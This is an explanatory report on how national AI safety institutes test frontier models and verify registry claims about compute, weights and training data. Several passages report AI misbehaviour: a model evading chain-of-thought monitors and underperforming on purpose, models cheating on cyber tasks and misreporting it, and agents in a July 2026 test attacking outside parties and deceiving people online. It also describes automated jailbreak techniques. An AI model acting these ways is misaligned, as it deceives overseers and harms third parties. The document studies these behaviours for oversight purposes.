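The Paypers reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. That is more than five times what Congress gives CAISSI in a year, but donations may not recur, and capital usually pays for buildings and equipment instead of salaries. The centre will also have to compete for the same scarce experts while based in a small city three hours' drive from Manhattan. Its advantage over CAISSI is that a state regulator with a legal duty to oversee the developers will be waiting for its advice.

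### The international network

The laboratories have a common forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Governments agreed to create it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia and Kenya joined before they had institutes of their own. China and India were not members.

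Members of the network agreed to cooperate on research, develop common testing practices, find shared ways to interpret results, and help countries with less expertise take part. The last aim matters most to the smaller institutes. If Singapore and Canada can rely on a British test, they do not each need a hundred specialists and an agreement with every developer. But the network cannot force a company to give more testers access or a member to share what it has learned in confidence.

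In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes did with theirs. It also fits the membership better, since some members have no institute, and governments can agree on measurement while they argue about regulation.

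The member countries may still disagree about whose measurements to adopt. According to NIST, CAISI's tasks include ensuring American "dominance" of international standards, while the other members joined to develop standards together. The United States has most of the leading developers but spends much less than Britain on its laboratory, so the other members may end up depending on American companies for access to models and on British researchers for methods for testing them.

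## How does a laboratory test a model before release?

UK AISI and CAISI, the two laboratories that regularly test unreleased models, do so under agreements with the developers. The developer supplies a version of the model, and the laboratory chooses which risks to test for, runs the tests, and reports to the developer and the government. The public may see only some of the results, or none. UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, are a useful example because the institute published two accounts of them.

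### The agreement and the version

The American centre's 2026 agreements with developers cover testing, research and information sharing, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). They also allow testing in classified environments, which matters when test questions draw on secret knowledge of weapons. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the centre renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST describes the product improvements that follow from testing as voluntary.

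UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Kelly (2026) covered reports in September that OpenAI and Anthropic might stop sharing theirs (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). OpenAI has since said that the institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber (*OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*).

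Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and the laboratory can test only the ones it receives. UK AISI tested one checkpoint of Mythos Preview in April and later received a stronger one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, attributes part of the public argument about whether Mythos was overhyped to this difference. Some people judged the model by tests of the early version, which was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, but Anthropic gave its early-access partners the stronger one. A laboratory's report is therefore much more useful if it identifies the checkpoint as well as the model.

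The released version can also differ from the tested one. UK AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the model went on sale, and OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests.

Testing shortly before release can also come too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. OpenAI now requires its own tests of a model's behaviour before it lets staff use Astra models widely as coding agents, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published at the model's release. A government laboratory that receives a model only after staff have started using it widely cannot warn anyone about the risks of internal use beforehand.

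### What each kind of access adds

Testers with the least access send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would. This shows how the product behaves, but not what the model could do without its safeguards.

Testers can measure what a model is able to do without safeguards if the developer removes them. The developer can switch off classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, or supply a version that has had less training to refuse. NIST says that developers frequently give the American centre models with safeguards reduced or removed. UK AISI can also have the filters disabled. The laboratory also needs a version with the safeguards in place so that it can test them.

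Some developers let testers read the model's chain of thought, the working text it writes before it answers. This text can show whether the model misread a task or was unable to do it, and whether the model mentioned being tested. But this evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When pushed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI got most of these results by instructing the model to evade its monitors, so they do not show that Astra does so unprompted.

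Testers who have the weights can also study the activity inside the model, and train it further to find out how easily someone else could remove a safeguard. AISI did this in October 2026 with open-weight protein models whose developers had kept dangerous material out of the training data. Leaving the material out worked as a safeguard but did not necessarily hold after further training, which testers could not have found out by asking the models questions. A company has good reason to refuse this access to a closed model, because a leak of the weights would give away the model.

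### Choosing the risks and the tests

AISI tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological misuse, whether it can act autonomously, and how well its safeguards work. No single kind of test covers all of these.

The quickest test is a question set. Testers ask the model hundreds of questions, and software scores the answers. This works well for testing knowledge, such as whether a model can spot the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Another AI model often grades longer answers, so testers have to check the grader, and AISI has published a statistical method for doing this. But a model that can answer questions about a task may still be unable to carry it out.

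In an agent task, testers give the model software tools and a goal inside a closed computer environment and leave it to work. UK AISI has 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In many of them, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, that it can reach only by exploiting a weakness. A program can check the flag, so nobody has to judge the attempt. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the expert tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent. UK AISI had earlier reported a score of 73 percent for Mythos Preview on expert tasks, so a three-point gap between two models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

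Other agent tasks test what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity, as well as its skill. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without instruction or authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Human trials measure how much a model helps people. Testers usually assign volunteers at random to two groups, give only one group the model, and compare how well both do the same job. The results can differ from the model's own test scores, because a beginner may be unable to follow a strong model's advice, while an expert may get a lot of help from a weaker one. AISI has run a pilot study of workers' productivity and large experiments on political persuasion. Recruiting for and running a trial takes a long time, so trials are hard to fit into the short period before a release. When the trial concerns weapons, testers also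 have to replace the real task with a harmless one that needs similar skills.

In a test of safeguards, testers leave the protections on and try to get forbidden help anyway. The number of attempts matters a great deal. OpenAI uses a strict rule in one of its own tests, in which the model passes with a budget of *n* attacks only if all *n* fail. If each attack independently has probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of passing is:

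(1 − p)^n

If each attack has a 1 percent chance of success, safeguards hold through ten attacks about 90 percent of the time, but through 100 only about 37 percent of the time. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so safeguards probably hold less often than this. Attackers can also automate their attempts. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique for finding "universal jailbreaks", which get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, and used it against the best-defended systems.

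### Getting the most out of the model

Testers can easily underestimate a model by giving it poor tools or too little time. Bringing out its full ability is called elicitation, which includes writing clear instructions, choosing the scaffolding and deciding how many tokens the model may use.

UK AISI sets different token limits for different purposes. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it allows only 2.5 million tokens for each short cyber task and uses a simple scaffold, so that it can compare models over several years. The institute acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt without it. With no limit, success rates were too high for the institute to calculate the measure it wanted.

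The institute allows up to 100 million tokens for its larger simulations, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit. AISI later showed that raising the limit changes both a model's score and how fast the most capable models appear to improve. A government comparing this year's model with last year's should keep the limit fixed. To find out what a well-funded attacker could do, it has to allow many more tokens, and even then the result is only a minimum estimate of the attacker's capability.

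### The 32-step network attack

A real attack on a company combines many skills that short tasks test one at a time. UK AISI built a simulation called The Last Ones to test whether a model can combine them. The model starts with access to a fictional company's network and must move through several machines to reach a protected database and copy its contents. The institute divided the attack into 32 steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study that reused the data, the institute grouped these steps into nine milestones, so a model that does not finish still gets credit for its progress. The software runs the model in a loop, and each time the model plans an action, carries it out with standard security tools and reads the result. When the record of this work grows too long, the software condenses it so that the model can continue.

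AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the improvement therefore came from the attempts that finished.

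In May, the institute reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the test in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the first version. These scores alone do not prove that the newer version was better, because with so few attempts, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere between about 11 and 60 percent. Another result also suggests that it was better. It finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site that the first version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts.

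| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (2 of 10 in an earlier report) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
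| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for The Last Ones. Officials can understand human times without a background in computing, but the times are rough. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its short tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Different experts could be faster or slower. Some tasks that are hard for people are also easy for models, so a model that finishes a 20-hour attack may not be able to do everything a security expert does in 20 hours.

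The Last Ones was also easier than a real company's network in several ways. The model began inside it, while a real attacker has to get in first. The designers had planted a route to the goal. Nobody was defending the network, much of the usual defensive software was missing, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* says that tests probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but that such tests are much more complex and expensive to run.

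### A harder network, solved at once

The institute tried to remove some of these advantages in Zero Energy, a simulation that took five months to design, build and secure. It models a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the simulation has stronger security controls and that its designers planted no route through it. They therefore did not know beforehand whether or how a model could solve it.

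Both Astra models won in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never won. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Several news reports gave five hours instead, and TRT Haber put the cost at $50. These lower figures seem to describe a single fast run.

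The test still did not fully match a real network. The machines ran automated protection, but no security team was there to respond, and the testers had turned off one important Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation. An error in the network's settings also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

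UK AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is fair with respect to elicitation, because a bigger budget or a human guide could only have improved the results. It is less fair for the test as a whole, because the lack of a security team and the settings error both made the task easier.

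### Checking the scores for cheating

A flag or a milestone shows that the model reached a goal, but not how. The AI Security Institute defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that the task forbids or was not meant to allow. For example, a model might search online for a published solution or break into the scoring software. Every model the institute tested for this behaviour tried to cheat. The models' answers were unreliable when testers asked about the cheating afterwards, and their chains of thought often contained no reasoning about it.

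An evaluator that reports only the automatic score may credit a model with an ability when the model merely found the answer key. Testers therefore have to check the transcript, the full record of what the model did. Transcripts of large simulations can be far too long for anyone to read, so software picks out suspicious passages for a person to examine. AISI has released two free tools for this kind of work, Inspect Scout and Transect.

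### Who sees the results

The developer needs details it can act on, such as the exact requests that got past a filter. It can then strengthen the filter or retrain the model, and the testers can try again if there is time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its pre-release tests.

Ministers need to know what the results mean for the country. UK AISI gave the prime minister its Zero Energy findings before he spoke on 30 November 2026 about human control of AI, and published them the next day. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the simulation's security design, published advice for businesses at the same time. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy technology chief, called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected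 organisation.

The institute usually publishes scores, the number of attempts, the token limit and the main ways in which the test differed from real life. The American centre has published no assessments since the administration's order in June 2026. In May, NIST had announced that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. The announcement does not list the models, the risks or the results, so an outsider cannot tell how many of the evaluations were thorough. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback.

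### Testing models without permission

A laboratory can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's agreement or knowledge. Western laboratories can examine many Chinese models this way.

The main obstacle is hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for instance, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 processors with 80 gigabytes each. The testers also have to set up the model without the developer's help, and if they do it badly, they may underestimate what the model can do.

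UK AISI and the American centre assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability, according to AISI. AISI also tested two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

These tests come after release, but they help governments plan. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a dangerous ability that a laboratory finds in a closed model today may appear within about half a year in a model that anyone can download.

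Laboratories can also test a closed model after release by buying access like any other customer, but the model's safeguards and the company's terms of use then apply.

### Joint tests

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share research, access and staff. They published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 that December. Joint work spares a developer from arranging two separate tests, and each laboratory can check whether the other's setup of the model affected its result. However, their agreement is weak evidence if both use the same flawed method.

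The wider international network has used joint exercises mainly to improve testing methods. AISI describes one from July 2025 in which members tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practices. UK AISI also agreed in May 2026 to work with Australia's new institute on evaluation practice and share research findings.

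### When a test goes wrong

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a staff member and reconstructed some of the institute's research activities. That agent did no reported damage, but three months later, agents in another test began acting against people outside the institute.

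UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, identifies 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. Agents also tried to deceive other people directly, and one left public messages that later agents found and used.

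Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs. The 21 percent is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort and some agents built on what others had left behind.

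The institute's staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They have found no evidence of real-world harm. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, put it more bluntly than the institute did, writing that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026).

The test was partly to blame. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also went outside the task's scope in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the instructions cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. AISI had earlier judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.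 It also cannot say for certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

The testers had given the agents internet access, so the agents did not break out of the closed environment, and stronger containment would not have prevented the incident. The institute's remedies are tighter limits on what agents can reach online, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It ran all its Zero Energy tests with the internet off. This protects outsiders but also removes tools and information that a real attacker would have, so the tests can underestimate what a model can do.

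## Which facts in a registry entry can be checked?

An official can confirm who owns a developer without seeing its model, but needs the developer's help to confirm how much compute went into the model. No current method can reliably confirm that the developer has declared every model it trained. Governments make little use of even the checks that exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and that none of them had an independent technical way to verify the figures.

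The table sorts the main fields of the 2024 registry design and New York's register by what an official would need to check them.

| What the official needs | Field | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | Names, addresses and owners | Company registers, share registers, filings with financial regulators |
| Ordinary records | Revenue | Audited accounts and tax returns |
| Ordinary records | Contacts | Call them |
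| Ordinary records | Licence and openness | Read the licence and try to download the weights |
| The developer's cooperation | Training compute | Chip purchases, billing records, electricity use, training logs |
| The developer's cooperation | Number of parameters | Count them in the weights |
| The developer's cooperation | Test results | Repeat the tests on the same version |
| The developer's cooperation | Security measures | Visit the site and try to get past them |
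| Not reliably checkable today | Full training data | Records show some of what the developer used, but not that they are complete |
| Not reliably checkable today | Absence of undeclared models | Partial evidence from chip accounting, inspections and staff |

Financial regulators are familiar with the ordinary records in a registry entry. Ownership is the hardest of these to check, because a private company's real owners may hold their shares through other companies, but banks and tax offices routinely deal with that problem.

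Anyone who has the weights can easily check the number of parameters. A 500-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter fills about a terabyte, so the file size alone would reveal a large misstatement. The average number of active parameters is harder to check because the inspector has to run the model on a wide range of inputs. To repeat a test, a laboratory needs the checkpoint, tools and token limit that the developer used.

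### Checking the compute figure

Suppose a developer trained a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for calculating a cloud customer's compute from the provider's records:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

The H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips actually achieve, since they spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. With 40 percent utilisation, the result is:

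(9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 100,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

A developer that used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model, three times the threshold in New York's law, might declare 0.9 × 10^26 to stay off the register. Officials could test that claim against several kinds of record.

Invoices and customs records show how many chips the company bought, which puts an upper limit on the computing it could have done on its own machines. They do not show what the chips were used for, or how many more the company rented. A cloud provider's bills are better evidence, because the provider counts chip-hours to get paid. In this case they would show 216 million chip-hours. According to Ansari, providers already collect most of the data that governments would need, but a provider's records do not cover the developer's own data centres or the chips it rents from other providers.

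Electricity use gives a separate estimate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes in its simulations that an accelerator board draws up to 850 watts, plus 250 watts of fixed overhead. At that rate, 100,000 chips would draw up to 110 megawatts and use up to about 240 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. If the developer claimed to have used a third of those chips but paid for most of that electricity, officials would have good reason to ask what the rest was for. However, electricity use is a poor guide to utilisation, because a chip doing badly organised work can draw nearly as much power as one doing useful work.

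The developer's training logs should record how many tokens the model processed, which the 6ND formula converts to FLOP. Suppose the logs describe the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which needs only about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of what the chips could have done. Failed runs, experiments and recomputation, in which chips repeat operations to save memory, might account for some of the difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that a developer declares at 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The difference could also come from training a second model that the developer has not declared.

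The estimate from the chips depends heavily on its assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Assumption | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|
| 40 percent utilisation for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 30 percent utilisation | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 50 percent utilisation | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| Chips idle for 10 of the 90 days | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| A third of the operations are recomputation, which the registry does not count | 2.1 × 10^26 |
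| 8-bit arithmetic, at about twice the peak speed | 6.2 × 10^26 |

Every estimate in the table is above 10^26, so officials could be confident that this developer had to register. The exact figure would remain uncertain, because plausible values for utilisation alone change the estimate by 25 percent in either direction, more than the 10 percent tolerance in the 2024 design. Officials could narrow the range with detailed logs, but the developer writes those logs. The law also needs to specify whether recomputation counts, because otherwise two honest engineers could report figures that differ by half.

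### Matching the model on sale to the registered one

A registry entry is only useful to a customer if it describes the model the customer is using. The exact way to check this is with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the weights. A developer could therefore put the hash in a registry without revealing the model, and a laboratory could record the hash of the checkpoint it tested.

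A hash is too strict for some purposes, because fixing a minor fault or compressing the weights to save memory changes it as completely as substituting a different model would. Yet the hash of the weights stays the same when the developer changes the filters or the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's question. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts changed how xAI's Grok behaved on X. With a closed model, an outsider also has to trust the developer to calculate the hash from the weights that it is actually serving.

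Customers can instead compare a model's answers with a reference sample, without access to the weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from two sources, A and B, and counted how often two answers had the same token in the same position. Their measure of the difference is:

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

S is the average number of matches between two answers from the same source or from different ones. If both sources run the same model, an answer from A resembles one from B as much as it resembles another from A, and D is close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate D each time.

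Gao and her co-authors ran their test with 25 prompts, an average of ten answers to each, and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. In the median case, the test caught changes such as compressed weights or a watermark 77.4 percent of the time. It always caught the substitution of a different model, except between some members of Meta's Llama family, where the rate fell to about 75 percent. The team then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced by the weights Meta had published. False alarms would explain only one or two of these.

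Other tests have been worse at detecting compressed copies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their compressed versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Earlier research reported that similar classifiers could tell entirely different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy. A customer can therefore detect the substitution of a different model much more easily than the substitution of a compressed copy of the same model.

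Some services also return the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the chosen token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent each model the letter "x" and recorded these probabilities for one token of the answer. They could detect a single step of extra training. When they compared a slightly altered model with the original, their method gave the altered one the higher score 91.5 percent of the time, against 67 percent for the test by Gao and colleagues. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents, instead of $146. The researchers watched 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. But only 23 percent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

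The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the tokens that the model outputs. It looks for prompts at which the two most likely tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model outputs. The researchers tried it on 131 services and monitored 53 of them. Eight appeared to change, and a provider's published list of changes confirmed one.

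These methods all give a probability that something has changed, but they don't identify what. New chips or serving software can alter a model's answers even if the weights stay the same. The provider may not know what changed either. In 2025, faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at their worst affected 16 percent of requests to one model.

A reference sample is also harder to get for a closed model than for Llama. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), for example, requires a fully accessible copy of the model. A national laboratory could solve part of this problem by saving a model's answers when it tests the model and comparing them with the public service's answers after release. It would need to save answers from a version with the safeguards on, since answers from a version without them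 would differ from the public ones even if the developer were honest. A mismatch would justify asking the developer for a hash and an explanation.

### Training data and proofs of training

A developer can show an inspector the files it used for training and support its token count with logs. It is much harder to show that it used no other files. A developer that denies training on virus genomes or stolen books is making a claim about all of the model's training data, including the data used to train any earlier models it was built or distilled from.

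Researchers have proposed proofs of training to link a model to its data. The developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals during training and records which data it used between copies. It hashes these records at the time so it cannot rewrite them later. An inspector picks some intervals at random, starts from the saved weights, repeats the training on the recorded data and checks that the result matches the next saved copy.

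The inspector can repeat a random sample of intervals instead of the whole run. If a developer had falsified 10 percent of the intervals, checking 44 of them would expose at least one false interval about 99 percent of the time. If it had falsified only 1 percent, the same number of checks would expose one about 36 percent of the time. A short addition of dangerous data is therefore much harder to find than a largely invented history. Repeating 1 percent of the run in the compute example would occupy 1,000 of the same chips for 90 days. The developer would not want to send its weights to a government computer, so in one proposal Ansari describes, both sides agree on a neutral cluster they trust.

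The main technical difficulty is that honest results may not match exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, and that these differences can accumulate during training until the final weights differ. The inspector therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer might be able to hide a change among them. Ansari considers proofs of training plausible but says they still need research and have no working prototype fit for regulation.

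Special hardware could produce the records automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a guarantee processor to each AI chip. When chips pass results to each other, these processors would attach "receipts" that record how much computation produced each result and include hashes of the data. An inspector could trace the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from and add up the FLOP. This would address the compute figure and the problem of earlier models, but only if the developer had used the hardware from the start.

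### Secure chips, power meters and inspectors

The H100 chip already has a secure area that can sign a statement about the software running in it. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that it is serving weights with a particular hash. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the feature did not yet support work spread over several chips, whereas companies use thousands for a frontier training run. Ansari also cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that count their own operations for a regulator, and that these chips would take another four years to become widespread.

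One advantage of power sensors is that an inspector can own them. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran one of 17 models, or did one of 25 other jobs. Their software distinguished between training models, running models and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The largest model had 21 billion parameters, and nobody knows yet how well the result would carry over to other chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an H200 to examine whether the current fits the work that the operator has declared.

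Putting one power meter on the whole building would be cheaper. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Using only simulated data, Kimpson and colleagues detected this rhythm in at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. They set the false alarm rate at 1 percent for each five-minute recording, which would mean about three false alarms a day at one site, but combining a day's recordings can make the test much stricter. Other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector.

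Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would hash all the data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later ask to see any part of that data and confirm that the operator had not altered it. The researchers have designed the device but not built it, and they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

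Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with invoices and read the electricity meter. Ansari rates it as ready to use but notes that it takes a lot of labour and shows only what was there on the day. These drawbacks matter less for a national registry with a handful of large developers than for a worldwide treaty. Officials could make a few visits a year now, whereas the best results from sensors come from single chips and simulations.

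### Models that nobody declared

Omissions are the hardest thing to detect from a registry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into two parts. Inspectors have to account for all the work done in known data centres and establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

For a known data centre, inspectors can add up the declared work and subtract it from what the chips could have done. This can reveal a second frontier model but is almost useless for finding a small dangerous one, because even a good account leaves some compute unexplained. In the compute example, an unexplained 10 percent would be about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model at three times the EU's threshold. A biological model at the special limit of 10^23 FLOP would need the whole cluster for only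 42 minutes.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) says that frontier-scale data centres use too much power and space to escape grid monitoring and satellite images. Training spread across many smaller sites would be harder to detect. Rahman recommends tracking chips, using forensic accounting, and encouraging whistleblowers. These methods would also help with a domestic registry, because a company that trains an undeclared model still has to pay for chips and engineers.

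### Penalties, records and whistleblowers

The law can penalise a false entry even if no technical test can detect it. New York can fine a company for each day that it leaves false information uncorrected. According to Rahman's summary, California's SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. A court could use emails, invoices and witnesses to establish what the company knew when it signed the entry, without having to measure the model.

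The fines are small compared with the cost of training. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 216 million chip-hours in the compute example would cost $432 million, so a $1 million penalty would add about 0.2 percent to the cost. The turnover-based fines in the 2024 design would deter large developers more, and personal liability for the executive who signs the entry might deter them even more.

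These checks are possible only if the evidence still exists, so a registration law should require developers to keep their training logs, bills, data lists and old checkpoints for several years. If developers must also send the regulator a hash of these records when they make them, officials can later tell whether anyone has altered the files. The records themselves would stay with the company until an auditor had a reason to ask for them.

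An auditor can compare those records with each other and with bills from outside companies. This catches careless errors and clumsy lies, because to fool the auditor a developer would have to falsify its invoices, logs and accounts consistently. A determined and well-organised deception could still succeed. Ansari describes a four-level scale of AI audits whose top level, which its designers consider not yet feasible, includes surprise inspections, hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception.

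Employees can reveal what the records leave out, such as whether the company has trained an unregistered model, how large it is, and what data went into it. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to implement, but of uncertain effectiveness, because their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the company. A frontier training run is hard to keep secret because it involves many people, whereas a small biological model might involve only three.

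Confidential entries hinder whistleblowers, because an engineer who cannot see what her employer declared cannot tell whether it is false. A registry could require developers to show each entry to the staff who built the model and to give them a protected way to dispute it. This would cost almost nothing, and those staff are the people best able to spot an error.

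## What do test results show about a model's safety?

A test can prove that a model is able to do something, but it can almost never prove that the model is unable to do it. Mythos Preview finished the simulated network attack, which showed that it could do so with the tools, tokens and undefended network that the testers gave it. A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, a faulty tool or too little time.

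Failing a test does not prove that a model lacks an ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial site. AISI warned that the model was not necessarily bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on ordinary IT systems elsewhere in the simulation. A newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower a month later.

A single success shows that a model can do a task under the test conditions, provided testers have ruled out the cheating that AISI found in all its cyber evaluations. However, no number of failures can prove that the model is unable to do the task. Claims that a model is safe are therefore harder to support than claims that it is dangerous, because they are about what the model cannot or will not do and so usually depend on failures.

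### Why a model can look weaker than it is

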